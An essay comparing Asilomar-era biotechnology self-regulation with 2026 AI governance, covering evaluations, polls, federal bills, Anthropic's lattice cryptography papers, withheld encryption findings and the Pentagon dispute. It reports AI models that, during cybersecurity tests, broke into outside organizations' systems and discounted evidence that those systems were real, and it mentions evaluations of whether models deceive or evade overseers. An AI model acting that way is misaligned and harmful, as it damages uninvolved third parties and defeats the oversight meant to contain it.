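### Near dangers and distant ones

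Critics accused the biologists of considering only the most immediate danger. Critics of AI researchers make the opposite complaint, that the researchers worry about distant catastrophes and overlook people AI is already harming.

The dispute became public in March 2023, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4. The Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for six months, so that they and outside experts could agree on safety rules. More than 30,000 people have signed it, but the leading companies did not stop. The signers warned of "ever-larger unpredictable black-box models" and asked whether people should develop "nonhuman minds" that might eventually replace them. Most signers were not training such models, so unlike the biologists of 1974, they were mainly asking other people to stop.

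Gebru, Bender, Mitchell and Angelina McMillan-Major, who had written a well-known 2021 paper comparing language models to parrots that repeat words without understanding them, replied within days. By Blue and Hogan's account, they complained mainly that phrases such as "human-competitive intelligence" oversold what the software could do, and that treating software as an independent agent drew attention away from the companies that build it and profit from it. They wanted regulators to deal with existing harms, such as the exploitation of workers, the taking of people's data and the concentration of power in a few companies.

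The first complaint is out of date. People who dismissed the warnings of 2023 as hype about imaginary machines were wrong about how soon such machines would arrive. By late 2026 Anthropic was using AI to significantly speed up the development of its own models, which is work that highly paid engineers do. The attack on Hugging Face showed that AI systems acting on their own could cause serious trouble. The reply may still be right about whether such systems have minds, but a system can break into a company's computers without one.

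The second complaint still applies. When an AI system attacks another company, discussion of the system's behavior can obscure who trained it and connected it to the internet. Anthropic accepts the point, at least in words, writing that "the safety of our models remains our responsibility." More capable AI also strengthens the worry about concentrated power, since the companies that own it can do more with it.

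Present harms also persist. In *We've Been Here Before*, Aidinoff and Kaiser cite a US government test of nearly 200 facial recognition programs. Nearly all showed large disparities, with false matches more than 100 times as common for Black men from West Africa as for white men from Eastern Europe. American police forces can buy such programs without any regulation, and they have arrested several innocent Black men.

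Blue and Hogan claim that worrying about distant dangers caused people to neglect nearer ones, but this is less clear. They offer no measure of attention or money, and some of their own evidence suggests otherwise. Only one of the three groups of Asilomar AI Principles concerned long-term issues. Another covered ethics and values, including personal data, and participants at the 2017 meeting discussed how to keep automation from leaving people without an income.

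The AI case also complicates Jasanoff and her colleagues' view that experts set a narrow agenda by sticking to dangers they can measure. At the 2017 meeting, many experts chose to discuss a danger that nobody could measure. In both cases, though, the people who built the technology had the most influence over which dangers were discussed, whether near or far.

The same is true of the new evaluations. At OpenAI, the initial assessments examine whether models try to deceive or evade the people in charge of them, and whether the company's safeguards would catch this. These are excellent questions, but OpenAI agreed the scope with each assessor, and nobody has a contract to study how the company's products affect workers or whether it should train the next model.

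### What older technologies suggest

Aidinoff and Kaiser think people turn too readily to one historical comparison, usually the atomic bomb project or Asilomar. They draw three lessons from nuclear weapons, recombinant DNA and police technology: self-regulation by researchers is not enough, people outside the research community must take part in oversight, and reviews must be repeated as a technology changes.

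Their nuclear example is a useful warning about secrecy. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard urged colleagues to stop publishing their results on nuclear fission. Some refused, and he could not make them comply. When fewer papers appeared, Soviet physicists took this as confirmation that the subject had military uses. After the war, the US government made whole categories of nuclear research secret by default. Officials then used the secrecy rules against critics, whose lawyers often could not see the information they needed. Many of the secrets were dangerous, but the people who guarded them also found it convenient that nobody could check what they did. AI companies that remove evidence from outside reports will also be tempted to use secrecy to avoid scrutiny.

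A technology can spread to uses that its rules don't cover, as the lie detector did. American judges began refusing lie-detector evidence in 1922, but their decisions applied only in court. By 1983 employers and others outside the federal government were giving more than a million tests a year to decide who should have a job. Similarly, a company can test an AI model thoroughly for the uses it expects and learn little about how customers will use it.

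The first lesson is a little too strong, since the 1974 moratorium held for as long as the biologists needed it. Aidinoff and Kaiser also credit Cambridge's ordinance with more of the city's later success in biotechnology than the record supports. The lesson about repeated reviews fits AI better than it fitted recombinant DNA. NIH could take two and a half years to revise its guidelines because *E. coli* changed little between 1976 and 1978. AI companies now release new models every few months, and METR's review of Anthropic's July models appeared in November.

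The likenesses between the biologists of the 1970s and today's AI developers are these:

- Some of them raised the alarm about their own work.
- They stood to gain from continuing it.
- They understood the technology better than anyone who might have regulated it.
- They preferred rules that they had helped to write.

The differences are these:

- The biologists paused, while the leading AI companies kept going.
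- NIH paid for most of the biologists' research and could cut off their grants. AI companies raise their own money.
- Biologists published their methods, so other scientists could repeat the experiments. AI companies keep much of their work secret.
- Recombinant DNA had harmed nobody when the biologists wrote their rules. AI systems have already contributed to wrongful arrests and attacked a company.
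- The biologists had one set of guidelines from 1976 on, whereas each AI company negotiates its own terms with its evaluators.
- Some AI companies have let outsiders examine unreleased models and publish their disagreements, which the organizers of Asilomar never had to face.

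## Can restraint chosen by AI companies hold up politically?

The biologists restrained themselves for about two years before NIH took over the rules and could withhold grants from anyone who broke them. AI companies also restrain themselves in some ways, such as by testing models before releasing them. In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI kept secret the details of weaknesses they had found in internet encryption. But private investors and customers pay for most of these companies' research, so no agency can enforce this restraint by withholding funding.

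### What kept the biologists' rules in place

| Support | Recombinant DNA, 1974–82 | AI companies, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Control of funding | NIH paid for most of the work | Investors and customers pay |
| Number who had to agree | Thousands of biologists, who mostly followed a respected few | A handful of leading companies |
| Competition | Races for discoveries and, later, for insulin | Rivals at home and abroad selling similar products |
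| Evidence of danger | Grew more reassuring | Includes break-ins at outside organizations |
| Pressure from government | Grants, and the threat of a law | Private reviews of new models, European law and several American bills |

The small number of companies should make restraint easier, because their leaders could agree on a pause by telephone. But competition law might prevent this, since an agreement among rivals to delay a product can look like a cartel.

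Competition is a bigger obstacle. Biologists raced one another too, but a university biologist who came second usually still had a job. An AI company that waits may lose the customers who would have paid for its next model. Foreign rivals give it another reason to hurry. In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) wrote that "American labs are not the only research labs." This is true, but it also serves the companies' interests. American biologists had cited European laboratories when they wanted looser rules, and a company can cite China whether or not its own precautions are adequate.

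The companies have shown some restraint. CyberScoop, a news site on computer security, reported that Anthropic had announced a six-week delay to its latest model to deal with security. A company can evidently survive a short delay. It probably loses even less money by keeping a code-breaking method secret, since it could hardly sell the method openly. We can't tell from either case whether a company would hold back a profitable model for a year while a rival sold one like it.

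### Tests that reached other people's computers

Cambridge residents feared that a laboratory experiment would harm people outside the laboratory who had no say in it. In 2026 this happened with AI. Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models broke into outside organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Its September report, "An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents," explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a setup error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that the systems were real. CNN and The Indian Express reported that Meta and Google had confirmed break-ins by their own models during tests.

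The owners of those systems had not agreed to take part. They also had less chance to object than people in Cambridge, who at least knew where Harvard planned to put its laboratory, because an AI test could affect anyone with a computer on the internet.

The companies can reply that they learn what a model might do by testing it, and that without tests they would release models they understood less well. This is a good reason to run the tests, but not to let the company alone decide whether the tests are properly sealed off. An outside inspector might have caught the mistake, because checking for an internet connection takes much less expertise than predicting how a model will behave.

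The European Commission, the European Union's executive body, plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as December 2026, according to a Bloomberg report that Reuters summarized on December 4. Since August 2, the EU's AI Act has let the Commission evaluate general-purpose models and restrict their sale. The Commission can also fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported. A fine that large could influence a company the way losing a grant influenced a biologist.

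But The Next Web also reported that some lawyers think the Act's research exemption puts the tests outside the Commission's authority. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but does not exempt "testing in real world conditions." The companies can argue that they had planned a simulation and connected it to the real world only by accident. The Commission could answer that the tests took place in real world conditions because real people's systems were attacked, whatever the companies had planned.

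If the lawyers are right, a company could face a large fine under this law for how it sells a model, but none for what the model did to strangers before it was sold. The NIH guidelines had a similar gap for privately funded experiments. In both cases, whether the rule applied depended on something other than how dangerous the work was.

### What the public thinks

Americans give AI companies little political protection. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports a February survey in which 63 percent of adults said so, 19 percent thought the pace was about right, and 2 percent thought it was too slow. AP-NORC published a poll in October titled "Most adults think AI is developing too fast."

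In a poll that ended on June 1, YouGov (2026) found that 71 percent of Democrats, 66 percent of Republicans and 59 percent of independents thought AI was advancing too quickly. A politician from either party can therefore attack the companies without offending most supporters.

Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 74 percent of Americans said they did not trust the leaders of AI companies, and 91 percent wanted the country to set safety guardrails. Someone who distrusts those leaders might still prefer self-regulation if they trust Congress even less. But together the two results indicate little support for letting the companies write the only rules.

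People became more accepting of recombinant DNA as they began to benefit from the medicines made with it. AI has not followed that pattern so far. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026) found that Americans were using AI more while their views of it became more negative. AI companies cannot count on popular products to make people comfortable with self-regulation.

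Poll respondents can easily say that AI is moving too fast when slowing it down would require nothing of them, and most probably have no particular law in mind. A majority can also be wrong about a technical risk. The polls are better evidence that a politician who moved to regulate AI after a serious accident would meet little resistance. The flu researchers' arrangement collapsed within two years, after accidents at other laboratories, and AI companies would start from a weaker position because most of the public is already against them.

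### Three bills and a reluctant president

By December 2026 members of Congress had three serious proposals for regulating the most advanced AI, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare in *The strongest AI bills yet*, a report in the newsletter Transformer. Each proposal would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and give the government power to block dangerous ones.

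| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Lori Trahan, a Democrat | Adam Schiff, a Democrat | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican |
| Who tests the models | Independent organizations | Independent organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main requirement | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | Approval before release | Government safety standards, including for models used only inside the company |
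| Other powers | | | Liability for a model's unintended actions against outsiders, and limits on how fast capabilities grow |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to addressing the complaint about tests. A company whose model broke into a stranger's computer would be liable even if nobody had intended the break-in, and evaluators could examine a model before the company's own staff began using it. The government could also require a company to keep a set level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let the government ban fully automated AI research.

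None of the bills would override stronger state laws. Congress deadlocked over a similar question about local rules in 1978. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (July 2026) called the Great American AI Act, another proposal, the best federal framework yet but harmful on balance because it would override state AI laws. Leaving out the override removes one obstacle to a federal law, but it may also remove a reason for the companies to support one.

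The bills are still unlikely to pass. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Obernolte, 2026) announced the original version of that bill in July with three sponsors from each party, but Representative Jay Obernolte had not joined the revised version by early December. Democrats will take control of Congress in January, but President Trump can veto what they pass, and they would need two-thirds of both houses to override him. Reuters quoted Trump in early November as saying, "I don't mind guardrails," as long as they did not leave the country far behind China. Later that month, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation."

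Trump's own administration has been less hands-off than this sounds. A White House task force on advanced AI told leading developers to hire outside safety auditors by December 31. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew. The administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. It is not entirely clear why officials keep this scrutiny secret. VandeHei compares it to "a secret regulatory regime," and Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act would in effect make the administration's current approach official.

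So AI companies no longer govern themselves entirely, even without a new law. This control has some input legitimacy, since voters chose the president. But people cannot judge rules they have never seen. NIH, by contrast, eventually had to publish proposed changes to its guidelines in advance. A company that objects to a decision may also stay quiet to avoid annoying the officials who will review its next model. The biologists' critics wanted government to replace private decisions with public ones, but officials have instead added their own decisions, which are also made out of public view.

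### Anthropic's lattice results

In November 2026 Anthropic had to decide how to handle a hazardous finding of its own. An internal version of its model Claude had produced new mathematics about lattice cryptography, which relies on hard problems about grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers expect lattice cryptography to survive attacks by future quantum computers, and two American cryptographic standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, depend on it.

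According to Otto's *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (2026), Anthropic shared drafts of its papers with independent cryptographers and the US government on November 16. It published the papers two weeks later. Several of the cryptographers belonged to the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 experts that became widely known the day before publication. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) appeared on the same day as the papers.

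The main result was a new attack for a quantum computer. The structured lattices it targets are measured mainly by the size of each component, *n*, and the number of components, *k*. Leaving out less important factors, the number of steps in the attack grows roughly as *n* raised to the power of log *n* times a polynomial in *k*. If *k* stays fixed, this grows far more slowly than an exponential such as 2ⁿ, so making the components bigger adds much less security than cryptographers had believed.

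However, ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep *n* at 256 and become stronger by increasing *k*. CIRG estimated that the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, even against the weakest versions of the standards. Older attacks need much less computing, and even those are impractical. CIRG expected other researchers to improve the new method but did not know whether it would ever become useful against real systems.

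Anthropic handled this well by giving outside experts time to look for a practical danger, then publishing the mathematics so that anyone could check it. The biologists at Asilomar had no comparable review by people outside their field, and METR had to leave evidence out of its report on Anthropic's research.

The company still made the decision. Neither Otto nor CIRG describes the government or the cryptographers as having a veto. CIRG's independence is also a limited safeguard, because companies can ignore its advice. Kanchwala reports in *Not An Anthropic Group* that Steve Weis, a security researcher at Anthropic, wrote that CIRG was "not an Anthropic group," but adds that the panel's website did not explain how it would choose incidents or whether it had any formal authority.

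CIRG asked AI companies to share which encryption systems they had attacked, including those that had resisted, and how much effort they had spent on each. This record would help everyone else decide which encryption to trust, since a system that survives a month of attack by a powerful model deserves more confidence than one that nobody has tried to break.

This was an easy case. Publishing an attack that nobody can carry out puts people at little risk, so the company did not have to choose between openness and safety.

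### The weaknesses nobody has published

In a harder case already under way, researchers testing unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI had separately found weaknesses in some of the encryption that now protects the internet. The companies confirmed this in their joint statement of December 5, three days after the NSA urged faster upgrades. They said the findings were unrelated to the lattice papers and posed no immediate threat to the public.

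| | Lattice results | Weaknesses in encryption now in use |
|---|---|---|
| When the US government heard | By November 16 | "Promptly," with the dates withheld |
| Outside review | Independent cryptographers, for two weeks | None announced |
| What the companies published | Full papers on November 30 | A short statement on December 5, without the methods |
| Who decided | Anthropic | The companies, in "close consultation" with the US government |

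VandeHei writes that private talks had been going on since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told officials that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the relevant mathematics. The companies had not broken the encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

Holding back the methods is easy to defend, because attackers could use them before banks and websites had replaced the weak encryption. Similarly, a person who discovers that a common door lock is easy to pick should probably tell the manufacturer before telling the public. But secrecy also leaves everyone else relying on encryption that a few people know to be weak. The companies are moving their own systems to newer encryption by the first half of 2027, and they know exactly what to replace.

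Others had to guess what the warnings meant. The anoni.net community's *An AI-found attack on lattice cryptography* (2026) describes a cryptographer who studied the NSA's list of algorithms to check and inferred that some of the most common ones were "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought." A security firm read the same list as a simple inventory. Meanwhile, the price of Bitcoin plunged as investors tried to interpret the warnings, according to Caputo, Pantazi and Kay's *The world is not ending* (2026). A public statement in November, even one without technical details, might have prevented some of the confusion.

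People in every country use this encryption, but the joint statement mentions only the US government as having been told. The NSA also has divided interests. It protects American communications, which is a reason to fix a weakness quickly, but it also breaks other people's codes, which can be a reason to keep the weakness secret. NIH had a milder conflict when it both funded and regulated recombinant DNA research. In this case the NSA did warn the public, and sooner than the companies expected.

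The government and the companies then disagreed about restraint. VandeHei reports that the administration asked the companies to pause this work, partly because officials feared China might steal it, and that it is unclear whether they all did. The NSA has disputed the reports (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work* describes possible rules that would require security clearances for sensitive research and limit what commercial users could do with AI. Companies and independent experts replied that such controls would harm national security (Geller, 2026, *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions*).

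In their statement, the companies cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who had argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. The argument is strong for cryptography, because the flaws exist whether or not anyone looks for them, and defenders need time to replace weak systems. It would be much weaker as a defense of building a dangerous new system, because the harm could be avoided by not building it. The biologists faced this choice of whether to create something dangerous when they considered joining a tumor virus to a gut bacterium.

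### "Who elected you?"

In November 2025 an interviewer on the CBS program *60 Minutes* asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who had elected him and Sam Altman to make decisions with such large effects on society. "No one. Honestly, no one," Amodei replied. He said he was uncomfortable with a few companies making such decisions, and that this was one reason he wanted regulation. Hashim and colleagues report that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called in late 2026 for standards that would keep people "in control of the future."

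Science for the People had asked the biologists much the same question, and the usual conclusion is that the public should have more control. Amodei and Altman have accepted part of that conclusion. But an executive can say that nobody elected him without giving anyone else a say in his decisions, and a company can support regulation in general while opposing each bill that would restrict it. A company's response to a specific bill, such as one that lets officials block a release, is better evidence of what it will accept.

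Government officials have used the same question to tell a company that it may not refuse them. In early 2026 the Defense Department wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. On February 26, Amodei publicly refused to drop these exceptions, while acknowledging that military decisions belong to the government, not private companies. The next day Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would treat the company as a risk to the military's supply chain, and wrote that the president and the American people, not unelected technology executives, would decide the future of the armed forces.

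Hegseth had a serious point, because voters can remove a president who misuses the military but not a company's chief executive. If only a few companies can build the best models and the armed forces come to depend on them, a supplier's contract terms could limit what an elected government can do. A different executive might use the same power to obstruct a policy that most voters supported.

But refusing to take part in something usually needs less justification than doing it to other people. A doctor who refuses to assist at an execution does not override the courts, because the state can look for someone else. Anthropic was in a similar position as long as the department could buy from another company. The government was entitled to take its business elsewhere, but penalizing Anthropic in its other dealings is harder to justify, since Congress had passed no law requiring the company to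 supply AI for those two uses.

Winning an election also does not make every official's request a public decision. If Congress debated autonomous weapons and passed a law about them, the company would have a much weaker case for ignoring that law. A demand made in a contract negotiation, or in a private meeting about code-breaking, gives voters little chance to object. People who object to unelected executives deciding alone in private have reason to object when officials do the same.

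Anthropic wanted more limits on military use than the government did, but in the dispute over encryption research, officials reportedly wanted a pause and the companies warned against slowing down. Restraint chosen by a company is therefore vulnerable both to competitors, who can make it expensive, and to governments, which can punish it. In the 1970s NIH used its funding to make biologists more careful, but a government that is a large customer can also use its spending to make a supplier less careful.

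### Recognition by the people governed

In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, the legal scholar Abiri (2026) defines legitimacy as a widespread belief, among the people subject to a power, that those who hold it exercise it rightfully. On this view, a company could build a perfectly safe model and still face a legitimacy crisis, because people could still question who gave it the right to set the rules.

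Abiri's main evidence comes from social media. Platforms gave far more people a way to speak, yet many users objected to a few firms deciding what everyone could see. Meta responded by creating an Oversight Board, which hears appeals and publishes reasoned decisions much as a court does. Abiri thinks such a body can improve how a company uses its power but cannot justify the company having that power. The same argument could apply to the outside evaluators that AI companies bring in.

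Abiri's proposed remedy is for legislatures, regulators or other bodies that people already recognize to adopt the rules for important AI systems. These bodies would publish their reasons, revise the rules in public and give people a way to challenge decisions. Companies could then translate the rules into instructions for their models, and outsiders could check the models against the public text. This would go well beyond Anthropic's experiment with a public constitution, because the company would no longer choose which suggestions to adopt.

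If legitimacy depends only on what people believe, even censorship can count as legitimate. Abiri cites research in which respondents in China saw online censorship as more legitimate when the government followed legal forms. People may accept a rule because they have never been allowed to hear the case against it, so it helps to ask whether they have good reason to accept a decision as well as whether they do. The polls show that many Americans do not trust AI companies, but if an advertising campaign persuaded more of them to, the companies' decisions would not become more rightful.

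A company worried about safety could also object that recognition takes too long. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it became law, which Hashim and colleagues call "a very, very long wait" at the current pace of AI. Researchers who find a dangerous flaw in a model should not have to organize a public debate before switching it off.

Abiri treats legitimacy as a goal alongside safety and does not ask companies to put off precautions until they have a public mandate. The two goals conflict much less than they seem to, because a company needs no mandate to delay a release, fix a leaky test or switch off a model, just as the biologists needed none for their moratorium. It has a much weaker claim to act alone when it wants to train or release something that could hurt outsiders. If public approval takes 18 months, the cautious course would be to postpone the dangerous step,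 although every company would then worry that a rival might not.

Withholding the encryption findings fits neither description neatly. It protected people from attackers but also kept them from protecting themselves, and a public debate about the details would have revealed them to attackers too. In such cases the public could still decide in advance who must be told, how long a company may keep a finding secret and who checks that it had a good reason for doing so.

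Some improvements would not need a new institution. Abiri uses the term "thin legality" for the outward forms of law, such as published, reasonably stable rules that apply equally to everyone. These forms cannot replace public authorship, but they let people see what a decision is based on. The administration's private reviews of new models do not meet even this standard. Officials could publish their criteria and the number of models they have rejected without revealing how the models work.
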